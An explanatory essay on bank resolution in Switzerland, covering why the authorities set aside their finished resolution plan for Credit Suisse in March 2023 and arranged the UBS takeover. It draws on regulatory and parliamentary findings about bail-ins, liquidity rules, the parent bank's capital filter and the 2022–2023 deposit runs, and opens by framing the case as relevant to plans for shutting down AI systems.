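# Why Switzerland did not use its resolution plan for Credit Suisse in 2023, and what this suggests about plans to shut down AI systems

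## How a bank is meant to fail without a state rescue

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two large international banks. Regulators classed it as a global systemically important bank (G-SIB), meaning that its failure could damage the world's financial system. In March 2023 its customers withdrew money so fast that it could not continue on its own. The Swiss authorities had already prepared a resolution plan for the bank. In *resolution*, an authority takes over a failing bank and imposes losses on its owners and creditors while its vital services keep running. The plan was ready by Sunday 19 March, but the authorities did not use it and instead arranged a state-backed takeover by UBS, the other large bank.

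Governments and AI companies have since begun to write plans for withdrawing AI systems that people already depend on, so people outside banking are now also interested in why Switzerland did not use its finished plan for Credit Suisse. Understanding the answer requires knowing how banks fail and what the plan was supposed to do about it.

### Losses and runs

An invented bank has 100 billion francs of assets: 15 billion in cash, 70 billion in mortgages and 15 billion in loans to companies. Depositors have lent it 85 billion, which they can withdraw at any time. Investors have provided the other 15 billion, including 5 billion of shareholders' money, called Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital.

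Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Under the first international rules, from 1988, cash counted at 0% of its value, a mortgage at 50% and a company loan at 100%. With those weights, the invented bank has risk-weighted assets of 50 billion (35 billion from the mortgages and 15 billion from the company loans) and a CET1 ratio of 10%.

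If enough of a bank's loans go bad, its assets will be worth less than its debts, and the bank is insolvent. A bank whose loans are all sound can still fail if it is illiquid, meaning it cannot pay what it owes today. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which the Swiss finance ministry set up after the takeover, draws the same distinction in *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023).

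Suppose depositors ask for 16 billion this week. The bank pays out 15 billion and has no cash left, so it is illiquid. Its capital is still 5 billion and its risk-weighted assets are still 50 billion, so its capital ratio is still 10%. To keep paying depositors, it must sell mortgages quickly, and buyers who know this might offer only 80 centimes on the franc. To raise 20 billion at that price, it must sell 25 billion of mortgages. The 5 billion loss wipes out its capital and makes it insolvent.

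Depositors who expect others to withdraw their money have reason to withdraw first, so even a false rumour that a bank is failing can start a run that makes it fail. Customers may also have sounder reasons to leave a bank with respectable regulatory ratios. Capital figures look backward, as the Expert Group on Banking Stability points out, and they do not show whether the bank's strategy is credible or its managers are competent. A banking group may also hold plenty of capital and cash in total but too little in the subsidiary that needs it.

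Banks have three defences against a run. The first is their own reserves. International rules require banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover thirty days of outflows in a stress scenario, and Switzerland asks its systemically important banks to withstand ninety. When reserves run low, the central bank can lend against collateral, provided that the bank is solvent and still has suitable assets to pledge. These loans carry a stigma because depositors who hear of one may decide to withdraw their money. The last defence is the public liquidity backstop, under which the central bank lends to a failing bank without collateral and the state guarantees the loans. Deposit insurance reassures small savers, but in Switzerland it covers only CHF 100,000 per customer and bank, so a client with CHF 50 million still has a strong reason to withdraw.

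### Why governments paid in 2008

When an ordinary company fails, a court freezes the claims against it and a liquidator sells what is left. A large bank is harder to close this way because other people's wages and payments pass through it, and no competitor can take over those services in a few days. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008 with no arrangements to limit the damage, and the disruption spread through the world's markets. When other banks then began to fail, governments chose to rescue them with public money.

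Switzerland rescued UBS in October 2008. Makhija (2024) reports in a case study for the *Journal of Financial Crises* that the bank had written off USD 50 billion, mostly on securities linked to American subprime mortgages. It had already raised new capital twice, and without more it would probably have faced a run, according to an account on the legal news site Mondaq. On 16 October the government put CHF 6 billion into UBS through notes that paid 12.5% interest until they converted into shares. The same day the Swiss National Bank announced in *Steps to strengthen the Swiss financial system* (2008) that it would finance the transfer of up to USD 60 billion of UBS's illiquid assets to a separate vehicle, the StabFund. The fund eventually took USD 38.7 billion of them, with a central bank loan of USD 25.8 billion, as Swissinfo reported in *UBS buys back StabFund*. The assets lost USD 4.8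 billion in the fund's first year, and the rescue looked as reckless as its many opponents had said, Swissinfo later recalled. Prices then recovered, and UBS repaid the loan and bought the fund back five years after the rescue, leaving the central bank USD 5.4 billion better off.

The 2008 rescue of UBS made money, but critics objected that the public had carried the risk while UBS's investors collected the reward, and that investors everywhere could now expect the same again. UBS had needed rescuing because of its losses, whereas Credit Suisse, according to the Expert Group on Banking Stability, stayed well capitalised until the end and failed because of a loss of confidence.

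### Who loses first

In October 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, adopted a standard for letting such banks fail. G20 leaders endorsed it the following month. The FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014) sets out twelve features that every country's regime should have, including legal powers for the authority and information sharing across borders. The FSB has since added guidance, most recently in April 2024, but the twelve features remain the overarching standard, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2024).

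The standard centres on the order in which a bank's investors and creditors bear losses. Shareholders lose first, followed by holders of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, high-yield debt that the bank writes off or converts into shares in defined emergencies. For systemically important Swiss banks, these emergencies include a capital ratio below 7% and, if the bond contract provides for it, state assistance. The state-assistance trigger can take effect outside a resolution, while shareholders still hold their shares, as happened in March 2023. After AT1 bondholders come holders of other subordinated debt, who have agreed to rank below ordinary creditors. Holders of bail-in bonds, which banks issue so that an authority can convert them into shares in a resolution, are next, and depositors are last. Capital and bail-in bonds together make up a bank's total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC).

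The 15 billion that investors put into the hypothetical bank follows this order, in proportions close to the Swiss minimum for a G-SIB. In this example, 9 billion of the bank's company loans turn out to be worthless.

| Layer (billion francs) | Before | Loss absorbed | Turned into shares | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' money (CET1) | 5 | 5 | – | 6 (new shares) |
| AT1 bonds | 2 | 2 | – | 0 |
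| Other subordinated debt | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Bail-in bonds | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Deposits | 85 | 0 | – | 85 |
| Total | 100 | 9 | 6 | 91 |

The loss uses up the first three layers and 1 billion of the bail-in bonds. The authority converts the remaining 6 billion of bonds into new shares. This conversion is called a *bail-in* because the money comes from the bank's own investors, not from the state as in a bail-out. The bank no longer owes that 6 billion. Without the bad loans, its risk-weighted assets are down to 41 billion, so its CET1 ratio is now 14.6%, higher than before the loss. The former bondholders now own the whole bank, and the depositors have lost nothing.

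Under the FSB standard, creditors have a right to compensation if they end up with less than a liquidation would have paid them. The bondholders here would struggle to claim any. If a liquidator had sold the remaining 76 billion of loans at 80 centimes on the franc, the proceeds and the cash together would have come to 75.8 billion. That would not have covered the deposits, so the bondholders would have received nothing.

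In the example of the run, the loans were sound and the bank lacked only cash. The authority can take the same steps here: cancel the old shares, write off the AT1 bonds and the subordinated debt, and convert all 7 billion of bail-in bonds. The bank then has 15 billion of CET1 capital and a ratio of 30%, but it still has no cash, because a bail-in cancels debts that were not due that week and brings in no money. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the FSB's review of that spring's crises, says that new capital cannot keep a bank's vital services going if the bank cannot pay its debts as they fall due. A bail-in helps against a run only if it persuades customers to stay, and somebody has to lend to the bank until it does.

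### The resolution weekend

Authorities plan to do all this between the close of markets on Friday and their opening on Monday.

The authorities begin by finding that the bank has reached the point of non-viability, at which it cannot survive without intervention. Under the international standard, they should step in before the bank is insolvent on its balance sheet and before its equity is gone. Swiss law requires only a "justified concern" that the bank has more debts than assets or serious liquidity problems. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor and resolution authority, makes this judgement and has a great deal of leeway. The Expert Group on Banking Stability warned that the further FINMA stretches its discretion to act early, the greater its legal and reputational risk, which can tempt it to wait until just before the collapse.

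The next step is valuation, though much of it has to start earlier. The FSB's *Principles on Bail-in Execution* (2018) distinguishes three valuations. The first estimates the losses, to establish whether the conditions for resolution are met and how much the authority must do. The second sets how many shares a bondholder receives for each bond. The third estimates what everyone would have received in a liquidation, for use in compensation claims. In a crisis these valuations are ranges, because nobody is sure what the assets would sell for, and a bank whose computer systems cannot produce the data by then will not be able to fix them over a weekend.

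Once it has the figures, the authority issues the resolution order. It takes control of the bank and overrides the shareholders' right to vote on what happens next. It may also stop the bank's trading partners, for a couple of business days, from using the resolution as grounds to cancel their contracts. Stock exchanges suspend trading in the bank's securities. Investors can sue afterwards, but the standard favours compensation over reversal, and under Swiss law a court that sides with them cannot undo the resolution.

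The order writes down the lower layers and converts the bail-in bonds. The Swiss plans use an *open-bank* bail-in, in which the existing company carries on with new owners. The American plans use a *closed-bank* bail-in, in which the authority moves the business into a new company, called a bridge bank, and leaves the old shares and debts in the old company. This gives the authority more time to settle the conversion. In some versions of the open-bank method, bondholders first receive tradeable certificates, which they exchange for shares when the final valuation is done.

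A Swiss order does not automatically apply to a bond governed by English law or bind an investor in New York. Countries that follow the standard therefore provide a fast procedure for recognising each other's measures, and the home authority sends drafts to its foreign counterparts beforehand. American securities law creates a further difficulty because it treats the exchange of a bond for a new share as a sale. The sale must either be registered, which takes far longer than a weekend, or qualify for an exemption, which the American regulator does not confirm in advance.

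Meanwhile the authority replaces the bank's leaders with new managers or an administrator. They need a plan for the business, because the customers who left had doubts that extra capital does not resolve. The central bank and the finance ministry arrange the liquidity backstop and announce it prominently, because it works partly by people knowing about it. Authorities in Asia need to hear the news early, because their markets open while it is still night in Zurich. On Monday morning the bank opens with new owners, a new board and a great deal of capital, and everyone watches to see whether the withdrawals stop.

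### One authority, one company

A G-SIB consists of hundreds of companies governed by the laws of many countries. If each country's authority took control of the companies in its own territory, the group would break up over the same weekend. Most large European banks therefore plan for a *single point of entry*, in which one authority, normally the one in the bank's home country, acts only on the parent company.

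This works because the parent sells the bail-in bonds to outside investors and passes loss-absorbing funds down to its main subsidiaries, partly as loans that can be written off. When the London subsidiary makes a loss, the parent forgives part of what the subsidiary owes it. This moves the loss to the parent, where the home authority imposes it on shareholders and bondholders. The subsidiary stays open, its clients deal with the same company as before, and the British authorities do not need to take it over.

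The arrangement is demanding for foreign authorities, who must hold back while the home authority deals with a bank operating in their countries. The FSB standard lets them act on their own in exceptional cases, if the home authority does nothing or neglects their country's stability. To make that less likely, home and host authorities meet in a crisis management group for each G-SIB, where they review the plan and agree on who does what. Many host authorities also require the local subsidiary to hold its own capital and cash. This protects local customers but leaves the parent with less to send to the parts of the group that need it most.

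### A promise to investors

The regime is meant to influence banks mainly before they fail. The FSB standard says that it should create no expectation of public support for a bank's solvency, and that it should "be credible", so that markets discipline the banks. Investors who believe that a bail-in will happen demand a higher return from a badly run bank, which raises its borrowing costs while it still has time to change course. If investors expect the state to step in, they lend cheaply, and the bank can grow into something that a government would find even harder to let fail.

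Publishing a plan is not enough to convince investors that particular officials, on a particular Sunday, will impose tens of billions in losses when another way out may be available. In Switzerland, those officials are at FINMA, the central bank and the finance ministry. The Expert Group on Banking Stability concluded that confidence in a plan requires all three to consider it workable and to be committed to their part in it. Authorities had used resolution powers on smaller banks since 2008, but never on a G-SIB.

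## 2008 to mid-2022: Switzerland writes its plan and judges it ready

Switzerland wrote its rules for the failure of a large bank earlier than most countries. A revised Banking Act, the "too big to fail" law, took effect in 2012, and the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, issued detailed ordinances on capital, liquidity and bank organisation. In November 2012 the Swiss National Bank (SNB) designated Credit Suisse as systemically important. The law was among the most advanced in the world until about 2015, according to *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the report of the Parliamentary Investigation Committee set up after the takeover. Enthusiasm then faded. The government did not want to apply international standards before rival financial centres did, and it made concessions to the two large banks despite the concerns of FINMA and the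 SNB about financial stability.

### What the law required

The large banks had to hold more capital than other banks. One requirement was based on risk-weighted assets and another on unweighted assets, so a bank with a huge balance sheet of supposedly safe loans still needed a lot of capital.

They also had to issue bail-in bonds, which absorb losses in a resolution, but FINMA let a bank issue fewer of them if it made itself easier to resolve. By the end of 2022 Credit Suisse and UBS had both earned the largest possible reduction, according to FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023). On the risk-weighted measure, the reduction was 62.5% of 5.7%, or about 3.6% of risk-weighted assets.

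The banks also rearranged their companies. Credit Suisse's top holding company, Credit Suisse Group AG, issued the AT1 and bail-in bonds and owned the parent bank, Credit Suisse AG. The parent bank did banking business itself and held the main subsidiaries in Switzerland and abroad. It moved the Swiss deposits, loans and payments into a subsidiary with its own banking licence, Credit Suisse (Schweiz) AG, which could keep operating if the rest of the group collapsed.

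Stricter liquidity rules for systemically important banks came last. The Federal Council adopted them only in June 2022, and the banks had until January 2024 to comply (Swiss Federal Council, *Systemically important banks*, 2022).

### Three plans for one bank

The law produced three documents, which people often confuse. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) describes the order in which they were meant to apply.

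| Document | Author | Purpose | What FINMA assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | The bank | To stabilise the bank without the state, for example by selling businesses or raising capital | Whether the plan met the legal requirements, but not whether it was ready to implement |
| Swiss emergency plan | The bank | To keep Swiss deposits, loans and payments running if the group was at risk of insolvency | Whether the plan was ready to implement |
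| Resolution plan | FINMA | To recapitalise, restructure or liquidate the whole group, including its foreign companies | Whether the bank had prepared enough for FINMA to carry it out |

If recovery failed, FINMA would step in at the holding company and carry out a bail-in for the whole group. If the bail-in failed or had no prospect of success, FINMA would put the group into bankruptcy and activate the emergency plan. That plan covered only the functions essential to the Swiss economy. A liquidator would wind up the rest of the group, which would cause damage abroad.

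The emergency plan that FINMA called "ready to implement" was therefore Credit Suisse's last resort. It was separate from the resolution plan, which the authorities chose not to use in March 2023.

### Green across the board

FINMA has published yearly assessments since 2020, graded in traffic-light colours. Credit Suisse did well from early on. In one of the earlier reports, covered in Swissinfo's *Three major Swiss banks not fully ready for new crash*, FINMA approved Credit Suisse's emergency plan without the reservations it had about UBS. It found three domestic banks unprepared.

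In March 2022, FINMA (2022) described the country's systemically important institutions as well on track with their planning, but with gaps, some of them in the large banks' preparations for a resolution. According to that year's edition of FINMA's *Focus on the large global Swiss banks*, these banks would not finish their work on valuations and restructuring until the end of 2022 at the earliest. The valuations determine the size of a bail-in, and the restructuring work produces the business plan that is supposed to win customers back afterwards.

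FINMA published its last grades for Credit Suisse on 26 April 2023, more than five weeks after the takeover. They covered the position at the end of 2022. Credit Suisse and UBS both scored green for their recovery plans, emergency plans and resolvability, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says*. FINMA reported that the banks had rehearsed the valuations, largely completed the outstanding work and again tested whether they could deliver the data for a bail-in within 12 hours, and that an outside reviewer had confirmed that a bail-in was feasible in the American capital market.

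When FINMA (2023) published the report, it explained that a green grade meant that the preparations "essentially" met the legal requirements and that the plan looked like a viable option. Whether the authorities would use the plan depended on the crisis. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, added that the plans had given the authorities options that "simply did not exist ten years ago".

That is a reasonable defence of the planning, but it also shows how little the grades could predict. They did not measure whether customers trusted the bank, and a green grade for the recovery plan did not mean that the plan would work. At the end of 2021 FINMA told Credit Suisse to take better account of how long each measure would take, and criticised it for showing their effects only on the group and not on the parent bank. In 2022 FINMA sent several written reminders about the bank's crisis preparations,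 but the grade stayed green.

The resolution plan was based on a narrower scenario than the green grade for resolvability suggested. FINMA later acknowledged that its planning had concentrated on crises that begin with a loss of capital. It had also assumed that two to four weeks would pass between the first sign that a bank might become non-viable and the point when it did. FINMA still intended to test in depth whether the measures that earned the green grade would work in practice.

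Nobody assessed the authorities' own readiness. About seven full-time staff in FINMA's recovery and resolution division worked on the two large banks. After the takeover, the FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* recommended more resources for FINMA and joint exercises between the Swiss authorities. It also recommended that they consider whether the legal criteria for declaring a bank non-viable were clear and flexible enough.

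### The missing lender

On liquidity, FINMA had assessed whether the banks could estimate how much cash they would need in a resolution. Switzerland had not decided where the cash would come from if a bank needed more than its reserves plus what the SNB could lend against collateral. Other countries had a public liquidity backstop for this.

The FSB recommended such backstops in 2016, and the major financial centres soon introduced them. By 2018, FINMA and the SNB were calling for a Swiss one. The Federal Council settled its main features only on 11 March 2022 (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council wants to introduce new tool to strengthen financial sector stability*, 2022). To protect taxpayers, the state-guaranteed loans would rank ahead of other debts if the bank went bankrupt. The government expected the backstop to reassure clients and trading partners even before a bank drew on it.

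None of this was law when Credit Suisse failed. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee blamed the delay on the Federal Council's reluctance. According to the Swiss news site finews, politicians and officials in Bern deliberately held the proposal back in 2022 to avoid drawing attention to the ailing Credit Suisse. If so, they faced a real difficulty, because rushing through a law on lending to failing banks invites people to ask which bank the government has in mind. But this can explain only the last months of the delay, which had already lasted for years while the bank was in better health.

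In March 2022 the Federal Council gave the finance ministry until mid-2023 to prepare a draft for consultation, so parliament would not have received a bill before Credit Suisse collapsed even if everyone had kept to the schedule. The government created the backstop by emergency ordinance in March 2023, during the takeover. The bill to make it permanent was still before parliament when the inquiry reported in December 2024.

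### The parent bank's capital

The other known weakness was Credit Suisse's parent bank. The group as a whole reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, comfortably above the minimum, but the parent bank was the weakest company in the group, and the rules had allowed this for years.

When a subsidiary loses value, its parent bank must write down its shares in that subsidiary, and the loss reduces the parent's own capital. The safest rule would make the parent fund these holdings entirely with its shareholders' money. When parliament debated the law, the large banks objected that strict rules for the parent would raise the capital requirement for the whole group above what lawmakers intended. Article 125 of the Capital Adequacy Ordinance, in force from 2013, therefore provided for relief, which FINMA says it opposed but had to grant. The relief let the parent continue to finance part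 of its subsidiaries' capital with borrowed money. If a parent borrows 10 billion francs and invests it in a subsidiary's shares, the subsidiary gains 10 billion of new capital without the group's shareholders contributing anything.

In 2017 FINMA replaced this relief with risk weights on the holdings. The weights would rise over ten years, so the parent would gradually need more capital. In the same ruling FINMA granted Credit Suisse a new relief, the *regulatory filter*, to offset a coming change in accounting law. The bank had valued its subsidiaries together, as a portfolio, but from 2020 at the latest it would have to value each one separately.

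Suppose a parent paid 8 billion for one subsidiary, now worth 5 billion, and 2 billion for another, now worth 6 billion. Together they cost 10 billion and are worth 11 billion, so a parent that values them as a portfolio writes nothing down. If it values them separately, it must write the first down by 3 billion, which reduces its capital by the same amount. It cannot mark up the second to compensate, because the accounts use cost or market value, whichever is lower. Under the filter, Credit Suisse showed such losses in its accounts but left them out when it calculated the parent bank's regulatory capital.

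FINMA estimated in 2017 that the filter would be worth about CHF 8 billion. It was worth CHF 15.3 billion when Credit Suisse first applied it at the end of 2019, and it stayed near that level until 2022. According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, without the filter the parent's capital ratio would have fallen from 10% in late 2019 to 5% by the third quarter of 2022. The bank reported 9.7% for that quarter, and the basic requirement at the end of 2022 was 9.4%.

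FINMA told the inquiry that Credit Suisse had accepted the stricter risk weights only on condition that it received the filter, but the inquiry found no evidence of this. It judged the filter lawful but inappropriate, because it hid the parent's true position and spared the bank from raising capital when this might have been easier. FINMA replies that the bank had to disclose the effect every quarter, so investors knew of it. The inquiry thought that outsiders could hardly have understood the disclosure. Outside experts whom FINMA hired to check the bank's valuations found that Credit Suisse had substantially overvalued its subsidiaries at the end of 2019 and again in mid-2021. FINMA then limited the values that the bank could count, though the inquiry found that this affected the filter only indirectly.

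The parent bank's weakness undermined the recovery plan more than the resolution plan. If Credit Suisse shrank or sold part of its investment bank, the subsidiaries concerned lost value and the parent lost capital, so this remedy was hardest to use when the bank most needed it. The resolution plan was less affected because a bail-in would have started one level higher, at the holding company, with bonds that the filter did not affect. FINMA maintains that the parent's weakness limited the bank's options but did not cause the loss of confidence. That may be right, but managers and supervisors would have found it hard to ignore the 5% ratio calculated without the filter.

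### Economists' doubts

Some economists and lawyers had argued for years that a bail-in of a large bank would not work as planned. In *Critical Reflections on Bank Bail-ins*, Avgouleas and Goodhart (2015) predicted that governments would still need public money when a large, complex cross-border bank failed, unless the causes were clearly specific to that bank.

In *An Anatomy of Bank Bail-ins* (2016), Avgouleas and Goodhart explained how the prospect of a bail-in can set off the run that it is meant to stop. Creditors can escape a bail-in by withdrawing their money or selling their claims first, whereas taxpayers cannot easily escape a tax. Creditors of similar banks may run too. Valuation could spread the panic further, because the authority's accountants would tend to assume the worst to avoid having to impose losses a second time. The sudden drop in the bank's published values would then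 make people doubt the books of other banks. An authority that acted early would not yet know the full losses, but if it waited, the creditors would be gone. Avgouleas and Goodhart saw signs that regulators facing this choice put off acting.

Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, accepted that the reforms had made banks safer but called the resolvability of systemically important ones "a pipedream". He doubted that foreign authorities would trust the home authority in a crisis, when it controlled the cash and computer systems their markets depended on. He also thought that valuing a bank properly takes longer than a weekend, and that voters often regard losses for a bank's creditors as illegitimate. Part of his remedy was more equity, which he and Anat Admati had also argued for in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013). If a bank with equity of 2% of its assets loses 1%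 of those assets, it must shrink its balance sheet by half to restore the ratio, unless it raises new capital. A bank that starts with 20% needs to shrink by only about 5%.

Much of Hellwig's criticism concerned the European Union, and the Swiss had done more than most to address some of it, by rehearsing valuations and working with American and British authorities. Officials also had evidence for their reply. The FSB (2021) concluded from its own evaluation that the reforms had made banks easier to resolve, and that market indicators suggested investors found them credible. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) reports evidence, published later by Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, that investors' expectations of bail-outs had not increased after 2008. *Too Complex to Work* (2018), however, had predicted that the European rules would fail to make the price of bank capital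 reflect its risk. In any case, market prices can show only what investors expect officials to do.

The two sides disagreed less about funding than their language suggested. The FSB had conceded in its 2020 draft that "further work may be necessary" on how to finance a bank in resolution, a phrase Hellwig called a candidate for understatement of the year. He wrote that authorities would "shy away from relying on bank resolution" until someone solved that problem.

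## Mid-2022 to 15 March 2023: the bank runs dry while the plan is made executable

By the summer of 2022 Credit Suisse had been through years of scandals. FINMA had found serious failings in its lending to Mozambique and its spying on employees. In March 2021 the bank closed four funds that it ran with the finance firm Greensill, which held about USD 10 billion of clients' money. The American investment firm Archegos collapsed the same month, costing Credit Suisse USD 5 billion. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee calculated that between 2012 and 2022 the bank paid more than CHF 11 billion in fines, settlements and damages, and CHF 31.7 billion in bonuses.

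Credit Suisse lost another CHF 1.9 billion in the first half of 2022, and rating agencies downgraded it in May. On 27 July it replaced its chief executive and said it would present a new strategy on 27 October, so clients had to wait three months to learn what kind of bank it would become.

### The October run

On 1 October 2022 an Australian journalist tweeted that a large international investment bank was about to collapse. The tweet didn't name the bank, but readers assumed it meant Credit Suisse, and the rumour spread fast, especially in Asia. The FSB found that clients withdrew up to CHF 12 to 15 billion a day in the first half of October. FINMA puts the withdrawals at CHF 92 billion for October and CHF 138 billion for the last quarter of the year, out of deposits of about CHF 370 billion. Clients in the Americas took out 81% of their deposits that quarter, and clients in Switzerland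 took out 24%.

The bank paid them all without borrowing from the central bank. At the end of September it held about CHF 230 billion of liquid assets, 180% of what the thirty-day liquidity rule required. This was partly thanks to FINMA, which had set the bank a special minimum of 150% after it ran short of funding at the start of the pandemic in 2020. In October 2022 FINMA lowered the minimum to 100% plus CHF 25 billion so that the bank could draw on these assets.

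The formula behind the rule predicted October's total withdrawals almost exactly, at CHF 91 billion, but wealthy clients with large deposits withdrew far more than it assumed. Withdrawals also continued after thirty days.

The 180% figure also covered the whole group, but the parent bank needed its own cash, in several currencies, to settle payments and securities trades. FINMA persuaded the main foreign supervisors to accept less liquidity than they had asked for, so the bank could move some cash to where it was needed. In November the bank disclosed that some of its companies had fallen below their liquidity requirements, although the group as a whole still met its requirement. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) concluded that Credit Suisse came close to insolvency in early October and again in late December.

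Credit Suisse's managers were slow to respond. They needed several weeks to estimate how a further downgrade would affect the bank's cash, and they regularly underestimated withdrawals. They did not want to sell assets on a large scale before settling the new strategy. The bank decided three times between October and December not to take an emergency loan from the SNB, partly for fear of how depositors would react.

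The strategy was to shrink the investment bank and raise CHF 4 billion of new capital. Saudi National Bank bought 9.9% of the shares and became the largest shareholder. Analysts generally welcomed the strategy but thought it would be hard to carry out. Early in November, the rating agencies downgraded the bank again.

### Drafting the order

FINMA had stepped up its own planning in the summer. In August it told the other Swiss authorities that it was shortening the time it would need to prepare a resolution. In October it cut that time to seven to ten days, down from the two to four weeks in its routine planning.

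In mid-October FINMA began to draft the resolution order and the plan attached to it. The plan provided for a full bail-in, a new chairman of the board, and the sale or closure of most of the investment bank. FINMA also drafted a bankruptcy order in case the resolution had no prospect of working. It considered breaking up the bank through partial sales but dropped the idea as impractical.

The foreign authorities had to be ready as well. The crisis management group for Credit Suisse normally brought together FINMA, the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the agency that insures American bank deposits. In November 2022 New York State's financial regulator, which supervised the bank's New York branch, joined the group. So did the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because American securities law would apply to a bail-in. The SEC's commissioners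 first had to approve the group's cooperation agreements, which took some time. Credit Suisse had American bondholders long before October 2022, so this work should have been done before the crisis.

FINMA began communicating separately with the Bank of England because English law governed some of the bail-in bonds and Britain has particular rules for recognising foreign measures. It also sent the group English translations of its German drafts while it was still working on them.

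Over the weekend of 5 November, the authorities feared that the new downgrades would cause another wave of withdrawals. Credit Suisse valued the group and its main companies using current figures, and about 70 people from the foreign and Swiss authorities reviewed the results. FINMA judged the data good. The bank repeated the valuation in March 2023. According to the FSB, the two valuations suggested that a full bail-in would have given Credit Suisse a CET1 ratio of about 44%. Converting only some of the bonds might have been enough to reopen the bank. But if the bank had then failed to win back its business, losses could have used up the smaller capital cushion and left bankruptcy as the only option.

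The bank could now deliver accounts for any date in the month within five days. This helped FINMA reach its target of seven to ten days and eventually cut the time to five. By early February 2023 FINMA considered the documents 90% ready to sign. It could not complete the remaining 10% until just before issuing the order.

Over the same months FINMA was also pressing Credit Suisse to prepare a sale of the whole group. The SNB's chairman had already sounded out the chairman of UBS in October, on the sidelines of an International Monetary Fund meeting in Washington. The authorities saw UBS as the only realistic Swiss buyer for a sale within days. Credit Suisse was slow to comply. On 29 December FINMA told the bank's chairman to produce a list of buyers and a data room, an online archive where a buyer can examine a company's books. Both were ready by mid-January. FINMA says that without this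 work UBS could hardly have checked Credit Suisse's books in the few days available in March. The winter's preparations thus made it possible to carry out either the resolution or the takeover that the authorities chose instead.

### The March run

In January 2023 Credit Suisse sold almost CHF 4 billion of long-term bonds and rebuilt part of its reserves. The FSB describes a gradual improvement from November, which is hard to reconcile with the parliamentary finding that the bank nearly ran out of money in late December. January and February were calmer, and few clients reacted when the bank reported on 9 February that it had lost CHF 7.3 billion in 2022.

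The calm ended when Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender with no links to Credit Suisse, failed. On 8 March it announced that it had sold securities at a loss of USD 1.8 billion and needed new capital. It failed to raise any, and the state regulator closed it two days later. Investors began to sell the shares of other banks, including European ones.

On 9 March Credit Suisse postponed its annual report because the SEC had questioned the controls behind the bank's accounts for 2019 and 2020. In the report, published on 14 March, the bank admitted "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. The next day the chairman of Saudi National Bank said publicly that his bank would not invest any more in Credit Suisse, and Credit Suisse's share price fell by 30%.

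| March 2023 | Deposits withdrawn (CHF billion) |
|---|---|
| Monday 13 | 1.6 |
| Tuesday 14 | 2.7 |
| Wednesday 15 | 13.2 |
| Thursday 16 | 17.1 |
| Friday 17 | 10.1 |

Withdrawals over the five days totalled CHF 44.7 billion, about a third of what clients had withdrawn in the last quarter of 2022. The bank had survived that larger run because it started with large reserves, but it had since replaced only a fraction of them. This time Swiss savers and companies withdrew more than the wealthy clients did. Trading partners also demanded more collateral, which used up more of the bank's reserves.

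On the evening of Wednesday 15 March, FINMA and the SNB announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and that the SNB would lend to it if necessary. The bank asked for CHF 50 billion that night, about as much as it had prepared collateral for. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that Credit Suisse had had ample opportunity to prepare more, and that the SNB had no power to make it do so. In autumn 2022 the bank had offered further loans as collateral, but they did not meet the SNB's criteria. The committee left open whether those criteria were too strict.

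### Why FINMA did not step in sooner

Swiss law lets FINMA start a resolution on either of two grounds: a justified concern about a bank's solvency or liquidity, or the bank's failure to meet its capital requirements by a deadline FINMA has set.

FINMA could not easily have intervened on the ground that Credit Suisse had too little capital. The group was comfortably above its minimum capital requirement, and the regulatory filter kept the parent bank just above its separate requirement. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee concluded that the filter limited what the authorities could do in autumn 2022. By granting the filter in 2017, FINMA had in effect weakened one of its own grounds for intervening.

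Liquidity was the remaining ground, and FINMA relied on it when it considered the bank non-viable on Sunday 19 March, with capital ratios still above the minimum. Four days earlier, FINMA had publicly confirmed that the bank met its liquidity requirements. Both statements could be true, because a bank can pass a ratio based on a thirty-day scenario and still face serious liquidity problems. But if passing the ratio did not rule out intervention in March, it did not rule it out the previous October either, when the bank was losing as much in a day as it did on 15 March.

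The argument against acting in October is that the bank was still paying everyone from its own reserves. FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders of a bank that met its requirements at group level, and would have had to defend this in court. It also had no order to sign because it had only just begun drafting one. In late December, when the bank was again close to insolvency, the documents still needed updating. They were nearly ready in early February, but by then withdrawals had eased and the legal case for using them was weaker. FINMA did not have a strong legal case and a finished order at the same time until the weekend of 18 March.

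There was also still no public liquidity backstop. In November the heads of the three authorities considered asking the government to create one by emergency ordinance. They decided against it, partly because Credit Suisse feared the public would take the ordinance as a bad sign. FINMA and the SNB disagreed about whether more liquidity could restore trust in the bank. The SNB thought liquidity loans could stop a sudden panic but not repair confidence that had been wearing away for years.

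FINMA maintains that it did what the law allowed. From 2018 to 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and recorded 382 points for the bank to fix, 113 of them high-risk or critical. It stopped share buybacks, demanded extra capital and restricted risky business. In April 2022 it called for a plan to strengthen the parent bank's capital in an emergency, and the bank responded by asking for relief from the rules. FINMA repeated its concerns in May, and in July it told the board that the bank's emergency measures were still inadequate. It could not fine the bank or choose its strategy. It regards resolution as a last resort.

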